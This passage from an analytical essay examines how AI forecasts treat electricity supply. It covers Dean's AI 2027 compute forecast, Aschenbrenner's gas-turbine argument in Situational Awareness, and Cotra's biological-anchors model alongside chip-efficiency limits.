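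Fifty gigawatts is also well above the 30 GW that Epoch AI's 2024 analysis projected US AI data centres would have in 2030. Epoch AI's later white paper with EPRI projected demand of more than 50 GW, but Dean's forecast requires that amount three years sooner.

### What the training runs would draw

The forecast includes five training runs for the scenario's fictional models, Agent-0 to Agent-4. For each, Dean gives the world stock of chips during the run, the leading company's share of it, and the portion of that share used for training. Multiplying these three figures gives the amount of hardware used for the run, and multiplying that amount by the watts per H100e gives the power.

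| Model | Training period | Training compute (FLOP) | Hardware (million H100e, own calculation) | Power (GW, own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | Oct 2024 – May 2025 | 10²⁷ | 0.24 | 0.2 |
| Agent-1 | Jul 2025 – Feb 2026 | 4 × 10²⁷ | 0.65 | 0.5 |
| Agent-2 | Apr 2026 – Mar 2027 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Agent-3 | Mar – Aug 2027 | a further 10²⁸ | 2.3 | 1.3 to 1.6 |
| Agent-4 | Aug – Dec 2027 | a further 10²⁸ | 2.9 | 1.6 to 2.0 |

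The Agent-2 calculation starts from a forecast of 38 million H100e worldwide. The company uses 14% of them and devotes 36% of that share to training, which comes to 1.9 million H100e. At 700 watts each, they draw 1.3 GW. The ranges for the last two runs use 550 watts per H100e at the low end and 700 at the high end, since the company would have chips from both years. Agent-3 and Agent-4 continue training from Agent-2, so each adds 10²⁸ FLOP to Agent-2's 2 × 10²⁸.

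The Agent-2 figure agrees with the identity in the first section. Running 1.9 million H100e for 11 months at 35% utilisation (Dean's estimate for pre-training) gives 1.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP (own calculation). The run needs modest power only because it is long. Finishing the same computation in 100 days would take about 4.5 GW (own calculation).

A 1.3 GW run is slightly too big for any single AI data centre in operation. Epoch AI estimates that the largest, xAI's Colossus 2, has 950 MW of IT power, and that the record has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Dean, however, expected companies to spread their largest runs over perhaps two or three data centres, and the company in the scenario has a network of campuses joined by optical fibre.

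Dean expects training runs to use only 20% of the leading company's computing power by late 2027, whereas Epoch AI had assumed that a developer would put 80% of its capacity into one training run. Research experiments would use 35%, or about 3.5 GW of the company's 10 GW (own calculation), and generating synthetic training data another 22%. A power shortage would therefore mainly restrict experiments. These can run at many smaller sites, but Dean also expects them to limit the pace of research.

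These shares are the weakest part of the forecast. Dean calls his chapters on chip production and distribution informed, but the one on how a company divides its computing power "a best guess". The 62 GW total depends on the informed chapters, while the 1.3 GW for Agent-2 also depends on the guess.

### The case for leaving power out

The forecast covers less than three years, and the power supply for that period may be largely settled from the start. A data centre that opens in 2027 needs a site, a power contract and electrical equipment long before then. S&P Global's *AI won't solve its own energy problem* (2026) reports waits of more than six years for a grid connection in the busiest markets, so a developer who wanted to use such a connection in 2027 had to apply by 2021. Companies presumably order chips only when they have somewhere to run them, which means a forecast based on chip orders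 would already account for the available power.

The leading company's 10 GW fits OpenAI's plans. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had 1.9 GW of capacity in 2025 and expects to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. The scenario gives its fictional leader 2 GW going into 2026.

Chips can also be installed wherever power is available. RAND's *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth* (2025) warns that US companies may build data centres abroad if they cannot find enough power at home. The United States would lose out, but the world total of 100 million H100e would not change. The move would matter more for the scenario's leading company, which is American and would have to arrange new sites within months.

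I find the argument from the short horizon only half convincing, because a fixed supply can still be too small. If nobody can add much power before 2028, a forecaster should add up the capacity of the sites already under way and check whether it is enough for the chips. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that the International Energy Agency (IEA) has since done something similar, tracking 93 purpose-built AI data centres with a capacity of 17 GW in September 2026 and about 50 GW once complete. The count leaves out AI chips in other data centres, so it doesn't refute a forecast of 62 GW. But the completed sites alone would fall short of that total, and some will probably open after 2027.

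The IEA also says that shortages of advanced packaging, memory chips and power equipment hold back data centres. Dean modelled the first two, and power equipment would be the natural third term to add. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026) explains why it can't simply catch up when chips arrive. Large data centres can take one to five years to build, about as long as renewable power plants, but work on transmission lines can take three to five times longer.

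Like Dean, RAND extrapolated the supply of chips. Its forecast of 68 GW for the world's AI data centres in 2027 is close to his 62 GW. But RAND treated power differently, concluding that the industry was already struggling to find enough of it and that the bottlenecks needed more research.

The short horizon also depends on the scenario's dates. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe 2027 as their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence at the time of publication, with median estimates somewhat later. For those later years, less of the power supply is settled in advance and far more power is needed. The successor scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), recommends that governments delay superintelligence until 2040, and says that in its scenario superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

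### The 70 GW objection

The essay in Friedman's newsletter criticized the forecast's power needs using a wrong figure of 70 GW for the leading company. As a reader replied, the essay had assigned that company roughly all of the world's chips.

The essay's figure of 70 GW for 100 million H100e works out to 700 watts each (own calculation), which is the rating of an H100 chip without its server or cooling. The figure therefore leaves out most of the equipment around the chip, but it also doesn't account for the better efficiency of later chips. These two errors nearly cancel, so 70 GW is close to Dean's 62 GW for the world.

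The reply is right about the chips but puts the company's power use in December 2027 at 5.4 GW, about half the figure in Dean's summary. The reader noticed that this looked small and calculated it another way: 14 million H100e would be about 2.3 million R200s, which at 3,300 watts each draw 7.7 GW. That is also too low, because some of the company's chips would be older ones that use more power for the same work. With 15 to 20 million H100e at the world average of 620 watts, the company would need 9 to 12 GW (own calculation), in line with Dean's figure.

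The essay's mistake is partly understandable. In a note on how efficiently Agent-4 learns, Kokotajlo and Lifland say that "the project" has 100 million H100e, which contradicts the compute forecast. Anyone who took the number from that note would conclude that one company needed more than 60 GW.

### Forecasts built on this one

The AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, extended its compute forecast to 435 GW worldwide by 2030. *Europe 2031* (Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, 2026), a scenario about Europe's place in the AI race, started from this figure and revised it down to around 370 GW by 2031.

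The AI 2027 power estimate was revised because of chip supply. The revision treats the supply of EUV lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips, as the most important limit. It forecasts about 700 of these machines by 2031, enough in theory for the chips made from 2026 onwards to draw 780 to 870 GW. If half of that capacity went to AI, AI chips would draw 390 to 430 GW, slightly more than the revised estimate. Annual growth in AI computing is forecast to slow from about 2.2-fold in 2026 to 1.25-fold in 2031.

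According to an earlier draft of the *Europe 2031* forecast, the AI Futures Project had also lowered its own estimate, to 300 GW by 2030. The draft describes the update as an estimate based on supply-chain bottlenecks. It extends that estimate to 2031 with a curve that gradually flattens, which gives 373 GW.

*Europe 2031* treats power as a reason to build in one place rather than another. It suggests that France, the Nordic countries and old industrial sites with large grid connections could attract data centres, and that faster access to power in Europe might bring some of them online sooner. It sets no power limit on total compute, because it assumes that the industry will make as many chips as it can, wherever they are installed.

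Leaving out power is a much bigger assumption for 2031 than for 2027. *Europe 2031* gives the United States a little under 70% of the world's AI computing capacity, or about 255 GW (own calculation). That is more than half of average US electricity output in 2023, and two and a half times the 100 GW that Epoch AI used as its demanding test of US supply for 2030.

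## Situational Awareness: power as an obstacle that policy can remove

Aschenbrenner published his forecast in June 2024, ten months before Dean's, and gave electricity a much larger role. His argument in Situational Awareness starts from a table of cluster sizes.

### From 10 megawatts to 100 gigawatts

The first row is the cluster that trained GPT-4, which Aschenbrenner estimates at 10,000 H100-equivalents and a cost of $500 million. At his growth rate of half an order of magnitude a year, each later row shows a cluster ten times larger than the one two years earlier.

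| Year | Largest cluster (H100e) | Cost | Power | His comparison for the power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW | 10,000 homes |
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 100 MW | 100,000 homes |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW | the Hoover Dam or a large reactor |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW | a small or medium US state |
| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW | more than 20% of US electricity production |

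Aschenbrenner uses a constant 1 kW per H100e in the power column and assumes in the cost column that a dollar buys about 35% more computing each year. Eight years at that rate would reduce the cost of the 2030 cluster to about $450 billion (own calculation), so the $1 trillion figure is loose. He describes all of these numbers as rough and expects the need to build new power plants to raise costs.

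A second table covers all AI in the world. Total investment doubles each year while the largest cluster triples, because Aschenbrenner expects a few leading companies to take a rising share of the chips.

| Year | AI investment in the year | Chips shipped (H100e) | Power, as a share of US electricity production | Chips, as a share of TSMC's current leading-edge output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $150 billion | 5–10 million | 1–2% | 5–10% |
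| 2026 | $500 billion | tens of millions | 5% | 25% |
| 2028 | $2 trillion | 100 million | 20% | 100% |
| 2030 | $8 trillion | many hundreds of millions | 100% | 400% |

US electricity production is used here only to show scale, since some of the chips would run in other countries. It averages about 485 GW, so the 20% forecast for 2028 is 97 GW (own calculation). Dean's 62 GW for the end of 2027 is not far below that. For 2030, Aschenbrenner's total is about four times the 120 GW that EPRI and Epoch AI projected from Nvidia's chips.

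The power column also seems to count only the chips shipped in each year. A hundred million chips at 1 kW each draw 100 GW, which is almost exactly the 20% in the 2028 row, and the 2024 row works the same way. If shipments double annually and chips last four years, older chips still running would add nearly 90% to each figure (own calculation).

### Why he expects gas to solve it

Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that money no longer limited the largest training clusters. Chips might take a year to arrive, but land, permits and power took longer, and people planning the clusters in San Francisco were asking "Where do I find 10GW?" There was little spare generating capacity, long-term contracts tied up most existing capacity, and a large nuclear plant would take a decade to build. He wondered, half-seriously, when technology companies would start buying aluminium smelters for their electricity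 contracts. Utilities had raised their five-year forecast of demand growth from 2.6% to 4.7%, but he thought this hardly began to reflect the growth to come.

*Situational Awareness* treated chips as an easier problem than power. AI used less than a tenth of TSMC's most advanced production, so it could grow for some years by taking capacity from phones and other products. Electricity had no comparable slack, and the paper called power probably the single biggest constraint on supply.

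His solution is natural gas, and he works it out for the 100 GW cluster:

1. The Marcellus and Utica shale, around Pennsylvania, produces about 36 billion cubic feet of gas a day. That could run almost 150 GW of ordinary generators continuously, or 250 GW of combined-cycle plants, which use the waste heat to drive a second turbine.
2. A new well yields about 0.01 billion cubic feet a day, and the cluster would need about 1,200 of them.
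3. A rig drills three wells a month, so 40 rigs could finish in less than a year. The Marcellus had about 40 rigs at work in 2024 and about 80 in 2019.
4. Gas plants cost under $1,000 per kilowatt, or about $100 billion for 100 GW.
5. A combined-cycle plant takes about two years to build, and simpler generators take less.

Aschenbrenner concludes that the barriers to supplying enough power are "entirely self-made". They include climate commitments, such as those of Microsoft, Google and Amazon, as well as permitting, environmental review and the regulation of utilities and transmission lines. He argues that a country unwilling to burn more gas could still loosen the rules enough to allow very large solar, battery, geothermal or small nuclear projects. He would accept burning more gas rather than have AI companies build clusters in Gulf states, which were offering them abundant power, because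 a foreign government could then steal or seize the most advanced models.

If American rules drove the clusters to the Gulf, the computing power might still arrive by the forecast dates, but in a place Aschenbrenner considers dangerous.

### The wells

The gas supply estimate is a little optimistic, even using its own figures. Its 1,200 wells would yield 12 billion cubic feet a day, but by the conversion in step 1, a 100 GW cluster needs 14.4 billion with combined-cycle plants and 24 billion with ordinary generators. That would take 1,440 to 2,400 wells, which 40 rigs would need 12 to 20 months to drill (own calculation).

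Aschenbrenner also says that a single rig could maintain production afterwards by drilling two new wells a month. Each well holds about 20 billion cubic feet in total, so two wells a month would sustain a cluster of about 10 GW. A 100 GW cluster would need 22 to 36 new wells a month, which would take 7 to 12 rigs (own calculation). The region has run far more rigs than that, so the conclusion about a single cluster still holds after both corrections.

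*Situational Awareness* calculates that if US shale gas output doubled from its 2020 level, the extra gas could generate 3,322 TWh a year. That would be enough for almost four 100 GW clusters, but less than the 4,250 TWh that all AI would need in 2030 according to its second table.

### The turbines

Aschenbrenner recognized that generators and turbines would be harder to get than gas, but he gave them only one sentence and judged that getting them was doable. Their supply has since become the weakest part of his argument.

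Customers ordered about 103 GW of gas turbines worldwide in 2025, 72% more than the year before, according to The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years*, an account of an industry workshop held in spring 2026. The article also cites the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, which put the average wait for a turbine at about two years in 2021 and almost five in 2025. Aschenbrenner's estimate of two years for a whole plant therefore matches either the current construction time once the turbine is on its way or the market of a few years earlier.

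Other estimates of the wait differ, partly because some give a typical case and others the worst one:

- The law firm Foley & Lardner's *The Great Power Up* gives two to four years for large turbines.
- A Mitsubishi Power executive told S&P Global in June 2026 that deliveries took five years and that order books were full through 2030.
- The US Department of Energy's *DOE Seeks Input on Gas Turbine Manufacturing to Increase Domestic Energy Production* has waits rising from two or three years to as many as seven.
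- The longest figure, up to eight years, comes from pv magazine's *Can solar and energy storage plug the gas leak?* (2026).

The queue has lengthened fast at GE Vernova, one of the three companies that dominate the market. The company reported that its gas equipment orders and reservations grew from 62 to 83 GW in the last quarter of 2025. By July 2026 the total was 116 GW and the company was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). In October it expected to end the year with at least 130 GW (dpa-AFX, 2026, *ROUNDUP/KI-Stromhunger*). The Turkish business daily Dünya puts the company's output at about 20 GW a year (2026, *Yapay zekanın enerji yarışı türbine takıldı*), so 130 GW would take more than six years to produce at that rate (own calculation).

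World manufacturing capacity for gas turbines is 60 to 70 GW a year, according to Mondaq's *How The Data Center Boom Is Squeezing Oilfield Services Companies*. The 100 GW cluster would therefore need about a year and a half of world production (own calculation), or somewhat less with combined-cycle plants, which get part of their output from steam. Delivery takes five years, so turbines for 2030 had to be on order in 2025, and a company that decided to build the cluster today would be too late if it ordered new turbines the usual way.

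Smaller machines could partly solve the problem. According to two EPRI specialists interviewed in POWER's *Gas Turbine Supply Chain Bottlenecks Could Reshape the Generation Mix in 2030*, data centres mostly compete for turbines of 30 to 100 MW, which take 18 to 36 months to arrive. Gas engines take one to three years by Foley & Lardner's figures, so Aschenbrenner was right that generators come sooner. But 100 GW would require 1,000 to 3,300 of these smaller turbines (own calculation), and buyers worldwide ordered 846 turbines of any size in 2025. A 10 GW cluster would need 100 to 330, which looks difficult but possible.

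Prices have also risen above his estimate, though this matters less. Dünya gives an average of $2,157 per kilowatt for a new combined-cycle plant in 2025. According to a Utility Dive column by an EPRI specialist, average gas turbine prices rose from about $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt in six months. That figure probably covers more than the turbine, since Wood Mackenzie expects the turbine alone to cost about $600 per kilowatt by the end of 2027. At $2,157 to $3,000 per kilowatt, plants for 100 GW would cost $216 to $300 billion instead of $100 billion (own calculation). The increase would add 12 to 20% to the price of a trillion-dollar cluster, and a company that could afford the rest could presumably pay it.

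### Pipelines and the grid

Aschenbrenner's calculation accounts for extracting the gas but not for transporting it. The cluster would use 14 to 24 billion cubic feet a day, equal to 40 to 67% of what the Marcellus and Utica produced in 2024 (own calculation), and the existing pipelines were presumably built for the existing output. Building the data centres at the gas field would shorten the new pipelines. They would still need permits, and Mondaq reports that state regulators have less time to consider pipelines because they are busy with data centres.

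The wait for a grid connection is at least as long as the wait for a turbine. According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's 2026 data, cited by Mondaq, the median power project that gets built takes more than five years from application to operation. Most proposed projects are never built. Of the projects that had joined the queue by 2020, 76% in PJM, whose territory includes Pennsylvania, and 60% in Texas never reached a connection agreement.

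A developer can avoid this queue by building power plants that serve only the data centre, which would fit Aschenbrenner's image of hundreds of power plants around one cluster. This approach has hardly any precedent at the scale he needs, since in late 2025 Epoch AI knew of no such project planned above 1 GW. Spreading the cluster over many sites would also help, and he noted that finding power in 100 places would be much easier than finding it in one.

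### How far the barriers are self-made

The grid queue supports Aschenbrenner's diagnosis, because a government could change the rules that determine who may connect and who pays. Some regulators have already responded. In December 2025 Georgia's commission let the state's main utility add almost 10 GW by 2030, about the size of the cluster Aschenbrenner projects for 2028. Three years earlier, the utility had forecast 400 MW. Climate commitments also seem to have become a weak obstacle, judging by the rush to order gas turbines. Data-centre operators make up about a fifth of GE Vernova's roughly 100 gas equipment customers, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026).

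The turbine shortage has different causes, which repealing an environmental law would not address. EPRI's specialists trace it to rotor forgings and to the blades in the hottest part of the machine, which few suppliers can make. Adding a new supplier is slow, and the candidates often supply several turbine makers already. Some large turbines have gone to building sites without their rotors or blades so that construction could continue while the parts were made.

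The manufacturers' caution makes it worse. pv magazine reports that they have raised output at existing plants but hesitate to build new production lines, which could sit idle if technology companies changed their plans. Their shares fell in January 2025 after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that it said used 40% less energy per task. A government could take on some of that risk by guaranteeing orders. That policy would fit the wartime scale of effort that Aschenbrenner has in mind, but it differs from the deregulation he recommends, and new factories take years to have an effect. Wood Mackenzie does expect waits to start falling by 2027 as manufacturers add capacity.

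PJM's auction for 2028–29, in which the grid operator pays power plants to be available, could be evidence of either a policy obstacle or an equipment shortage. The price reached the permitted maximum, yet PJM fell about 6.8 GW short, and new plants and upgrades contributed only 525 MW, according to Dünya. Someone who shares Aschenbrenner's view could blame the price cap, which is a policy. But turbine makers' order books suggest that a higher price would mostly have changed who got the turbines rather than increased the supply.

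Policy can probably remove much of the power obstacle, but more slowly than *Situational Awareness* assumed. Its argument holds up reasonably well for 10 GW. For 100 GW in 2030, the argument required a decision to expand turbine production soon after the essay was written.

### What AGI by 2027 requires

Reaching AGI by Aschenbrenner's best-known date would take much less electricity than his largest cluster. He thinks it "pretty likely" that a cluster of about $100 billion or less will be enough, and that the trillion-dollar cluster will be needed only if AGI proves harder than he expects. At the table's rate of about $10 billion per gigawatt, $100 billion corresponds to 10 GW. At the prices in Epoch AI's example of a 10 GW run, which total $240 billion including servers, it would buy only about 4 GW (own calculation).

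The forecast of AGI by 2027 does not strictly require even 10 GW. Situational Awareness defines AGI as a model that can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, and its essay arguing for 2027 counts the orders of magnitude of effective compute gained since GPT-4. It describes a hundredfold increase in physical compute by the end of 2027 as "very likely" and a thousandfold increase, with a cluster costing $100 billion or more, as plausible. It estimates that algorithmic progress will add another one to three orders of magnitude, with a best guess of two. The estimated total is three to six orders of magnitude, with a best guess of about five.

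If a lack of power held the largest cluster at 1 GW until the end of 2027, physical computing and algorithms would each contribute two orders of magnitude. The total of four (own calculation) is below Aschenbrenner's best guess but well inside his range. Failing to build the 100 GW cluster in 2030 would not change the 2027 date, but a shortage at 1 to 10 GW in 2026 and 2027 could, and he wrote that power was already the binding constraint at that scale.

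His forecast also relies on gains that need little extra training. He expects models to learn to work on a problem for the equivalent of months, making good use of millions of tokens, compared with hundreds for GPT-4. He cites an experiment with the board game Hex in which about 1.2 orders of magnitude more computing during play made up for one order of magnitude less in training. If language models behave similarly, a developer without enough power for one huge training run could get some of the same capability by using more computing per answer with a smaller model. Each answer would then take more electricity, so the shortage would limit how many such models could run at once.

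### "This decade or bust"

An addendum to the same essay explains why Aschenbrenner gives so much probability to AGI arriving in the 2020s. He used to think it arbitrary to favour one decade. He now thinks the main uncertainty is how many orders of magnitude of effective compute AGI will take, and that effective compute is growing at a very uneven rate. He estimates growth of about five orders of magnitude in the four years to 2027 and more than ten over the decade. At its best, Moore's law, the long-run improvement in computer chips, delivered 1 to 1.5 per decade.

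If each order of magnitude is about equally likely to be the one that produces AGI, then AGI is more likely to arrive in years when developers cross more of them. A sceptic who thinks AGI is very hard to build can accept this. They would put less probability on the decade as a whole, but the most likely year would still fall near its end.

He expects the pace to drop after the early 2030s because three sources of growth can happen only once:

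- **Spending.** Companies went from paying $1 million for a model to planning clusters of $100 billion or $1 trillion. Much more than that is beyond what even large companies, or a national economy, can afford, so spending would afterwards grow with the economy, at about 2% a year.
- **Hardware.** Chips improved quickly as designers specialised them for AI and moved to shorter number formats. Once the chips are fully specialised, only the slower general improvement remains.
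- **Algorithms.** Research budgets and staff have expanded quickly, and eventually most of the people suited to the work will already be doing it. He is least certain about this one.

If spending grew by 2% a year, it would take 116 years to increase tenfold. If chips also improved at the old rate of Moore's law, each tenfold gain in physical computing power would take six to nine years, compared with two at present (own calculation). Aschenbrenner expects slow progress for a long time if this rapid scale-up ends without AGI.

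The addendum does not list power, but the same reasoning applies because AI can go from 1% of a country's electricity to a large share only once. Another tenfold step after the 100 GW cluster would need 1,000 GW, about twice the average output of the United States (own calculation), unless chips became much more efficient.

Unlike a limit on money, a power shortage could delay the growth in compute without reducing its total. If turbines arrive three years late, companies reach the trillion-dollar cluster three years late but still cross the same orders of magnitude. Rapid growth would continue into the 2030s, and the slower growth after it would begin later. This assumes that investors keep spending while chips without electricity earn nothing, but Aschenbrenner says each new round of spending depends on returns from the last.

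## Biological anchors and related models: power inside the price of computing

The biological-anchors model in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report has a much longer horizon than the other three forecasts. For each year up to 2100, it estimates the probability that someone could afford to train transformative AI. Electricity enters the model only through the long-run price of computing, which matters more over that horizon than a five-year wait for turbines.

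### From brains to a date

On the podcast AXRP (2021), Cotra described transformative AI as software that makes the economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25.

Nobody knows how much computation it would take to train such software, so Cotra looked at the processes that produced human intelligence. She estimated the computation involved in a human brain, in a human lifetime of learning and in evolution. She combined six such comparisons, or anchors, into one probability distribution, which therefore covers more than 20 orders of magnitude. The anchors have a combined weight of 90%, and the other 10% covers the possibility that all of them are much too low.

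The distribution gives the requirement for the machine-learning methods of 2020. Three further forecasts determine when someone could meet it:

- **Price:** how many FLOP a dollar buys, assuming that hardware runs at about a third of its peak speed.
- **Spending:** how many dollars a company or government would put into one training run.
- **Algorithmic progress:** how much less computation the same result takes than it did in 2020.

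Multiplying the three gives the effective compute that the largest buyer can afford. If a dollar buys 10¹⁹ FLOP, the buyer can spend $10 billion and methods have improved a hundredfold, the effective compute is 10³¹ FLOP (own illustration). The probability for that year is the share of the distribution that lies below 10³¹.

According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra spent most of her time on the distribution and relatively little on the other three forecasts. The part of the model that electricity could affect therefore received the least work.

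*Biological Anchors*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the report's probability of transformative AI as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040, giving probabilities of 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had loosened her definition of transformative AI, thought it more likely that training on short tasks would be enough, and had seen faster progress than she expected. She listed regulation and the massive investment AI would need among the reasons for later dates.

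### A small part of the bill

A price per FLOP includes electricity if it is based on renting a chip in a cloud data centre, but not if it is based on buying one. For current hardware the choice makes little difference. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, put the price of an H100 at $30,000 and the cost of its electricity over five years at about $3,000, assuming 700 watts and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. At 1,700 watts per chip, Epoch AI's figure for the whole site, the electricity would cost about $7,500, or a quarter of the chip's price (own calculation).

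Cotra's approach is easiest to defend on these numbers. If electricity tripled in price, the combined cost of an H100 and the power for the chip itself would rise by 18%. With computing per dollar doubling every two years, about six months of progress would offset the increase (own calculation).

Electricity supply can also grow over decades. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, noted that the world was installing about 150 GW of solar panels a year, which deliver about 30 GW on average, and that installations were growing by more than 20% a year. At that rate, the panels installed in 2043 alone would deliver more than 1,000 GW on average. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are sceptical of early dates for transformative AGI, so they had no reason to exaggerate the growth in solar power.

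The objection is that the model assumes anyone with enough money can buy as many FLOP as they want at the going rate. In the short run, higher prices add little to the supply of equipment such as gas turbines, so a shortage can stop a training run that the model counts as affordable.

How much this matters depends on the date. The model's 10% probability of transformative AI by 2031 comes from cases where the computing required is near the low end of the distribution, which might take only a few gigawatts. Around the median date, the required training runs are far larger, but the power industry would have had decades to prepare for them.

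### A run of 10³³ FLOP

A run of 10³³ FLOP is well inside Cotra's distribution and 5,000 times larger than the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP that Epoch AI considers feasible by 2030. At the efficiency Epoch AI expects for that year, the power it would take is as follows (own calculation):

- An H100 does about 4.7 × 10¹¹ useful operations per joule, counting the whole site and 40% utilisation. A fourfold improvement by 2030 makes about 2 × 10¹².
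- 10³³ FLOP ÷ 2 × 10¹² = 5 × 10²⁰ joules.
- 300 days = 2.6 × 10⁷ seconds.
- 5 × 10²⁰ ÷ 2.6 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.9 × 10¹³ watts, or about 20,000 GW.

By Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' figures, the world uses a little over 20,000 GW of energy in all forms, including fuel for cars and heating, and about a third of it goes into making electricity. The run would need nearly three times the amount used to make electricity. To run on 100 GW, the size of Aschenbrenner's largest cluster, it would need chips about 190 times as efficient as those expected for 2030, or about 1,900 times as efficient to run on 10 GW.

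Algorithmic progress could close much of the gap, because Cotra's compute requirement assumes 2020 methods. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation, draws on studies in which the computation needed for a given benchmark score halved every 9 to 16 months. Ten years at the slower rate would reduce 10³³ FLOP to about 5 × 10³⁰, and the power needed in 2030 to about 110 GW. At the faster rate, the run would need only 2 GW (own calculation). However, the studies measured progress on existing tasks, and the computation needed for transformative AI may not fall as fast. The run can therefore be ruled out for 2030 only if it takes 10³³ physical operations.

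Under a price-based model, that run would also be out of reach in 2030, because the chips alone would cost about $30 trillion. The two approaches diverge later, because computing per dollar has been doubling every two years and computing per watt only every three. The table extends both trends for a run of 10³³ physical FLOP (own calculation). The calculation starts from an H100 that costs $30,000 and lasts five years, applies the eightfold gain in computing per dollar that Epoch AI's trend implies by 2030, and includes the cost of the chips only for the time the run uses them. Servers, buildings and any rise in electricity prices would add to the total.

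| Year | Cost of chips | Cost of electricity at 10 cents per kWh | Power for 300 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | $30 trillion | $14 trillion | 19,000 GW |
| 2036 | $3.7 trillion | $3.5 trillion | 4,800 GW |
| 2042 | $460 billion | $870 billion | 1,200 GW |
| 2048 | $58 billion | $220 billion | 300 GW |

Electricity costs less than the chips at first, but more after about six years. With today's chips, it is a small enough share of the cost of computing to leave out of the model. If both trends last into the 2040s, that will no longer be true for the runs that Cotra's model expects then.

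Suppose a government would spend $1 trillion on the run. If the model counted only the cost of chips, the run would become affordable around 2040, when it would draw about 2,000 GW, four times the average output of the United States. Including the electricity bill moves the date to about 2043. The run would still draw nearly 1,000 GW, so a single buyer would need twice the country's output for most of a year. Including the price of electricity therefore corrects only part of the error, because using 10 cents per kilowatt-hour assumes that someone can deliver that much power.

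### How efficient ordinary chips can become

The table assumes chips keep getting more efficient until 2048. Ho and colleagues estimated where that progress would end for CMOS, the technology behind nearly all current processors. They added up the electricity a chip turns into heat in each of the two main ways.

The first is switching transistors. An operation on 4-bit numbers needs 30 to 3,000 switching events, depending on how much of the chip's circuitry controls the calculation. Each switch wastes at least 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules. Landauer's limit is the physical minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, and storing bits reliably takes 10 to 100 times that much.

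The second is charging the wires between transistors. This energy depends on the wires' length, their capacitance (capacity to hold charge) per centimetre, and the square of the voltage. Capacitance per centimetre has hardly changed in 15 years, so improvement must come mainly from shorter wires and lower voltage. Ho and colleagues considered 0.1 volts the lowest practical value, compared with about 0.7 today. They also found that the current leaking through idle transistors was negligible.

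They then repeatedly drew random values for each quantity from its plausible range. The central result was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule with 4-bit numbers, uncertain by about a factor of five in either direction. They assumed that the energy per operation grows with the square of the number's length in bits, which gives 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule for 16-bit numbers, or 207 times the efficiency of the H100. If efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, the trend they cite, chips would reach that level about 21 years after the H100 (own calculation), in the mid-2040s.

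These figures are for a chip running at full speed. The next table applies them to the 10³³ FLOP run, assuming 40% utilisation and today's ratio of site power to chip power (own calculation).

| Number format | Limit for the chip (operations per joule) | Useful operations per joule for the site | Power for 10³³ FLOP in 300 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 4.8 × 10¹³ | 800 GW |
| 8-bit | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 1.9 × 10¹⁴ | 200 GW |
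| 4-bit | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 7.7 × 10¹⁴ | 50 GW |

With 8-bit numbers, the efficiency trend in the cost table would reach the limit around 2050, close to the median date in Cotra's report. A run of 10³³ FLOP would then need about 200 GW, or 40 to 1,000 GW allowing for the factor of five. That is physically possible with ordinary chips, but at the central estimate it would take a large part of a big country's electricity. A run of 10³⁵ FLOP, also within Cotra's distribution, would need 20,000 GW even at the limit. Only better methods or a different kind of chip would help with requirements that high.

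Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* puts the ceiling at 3 × 10¹⁹ 8-bit operations per joule, about 25,000 times the 8-bit equivalent of Ho and colleagues' figure (own calculation). It assumes that an operation erases about ten bits and that each erasure uses only Landauer's minimum energy. It leaves out the energy that a real circuit needs for wires, for reliability and for switching its many transistors. At that efficiency, the chips for the 10³³ FLOP run would need little more than 1 MW (own calculation), less than a tenth of what GPT-4's cluster drew.

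The lower estimate is more useful for a forecast that runs to 2050, because manufacturers could plausibly reach it by improving the chips they make now. Both estimates apply only to irreversible computing, in which a chip loses the energy stored in its circuits at every step. Reversible designs would recover some of that energy and could exceed either limit, but Ho and colleagues left them out because they would require a substantial hardware redesign.

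The limit on efficiency also limits how far the price of computing can fall. Even if chips were free, a buyer would have to pay for the energy, so at current electricity prices a dollar can buy only so many FLOP. This gives forecasters a physical reason to assume that the price of computing will eventually stop falling.

### Energy in Davidson's model and GATE

Tom Davidson used that reasoning in his 2023 model of AI takeoff, published by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The model estimates the time it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of human tasks to AI that could do all of them. It divides the gap in effective compute between the two by how fast research and rising investment increase effective compute. In the model, energy sets an upper limit on FLOP per dollar.

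*GATE* uses Davidson's procedure to set its own ceiling:

1. Chips reach 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, which is Ho and colleagues' central estimate rounded up.
2. The price of electricity falls from 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to 1 cent, so a dollar buys 3.6 × 10⁸ joules.
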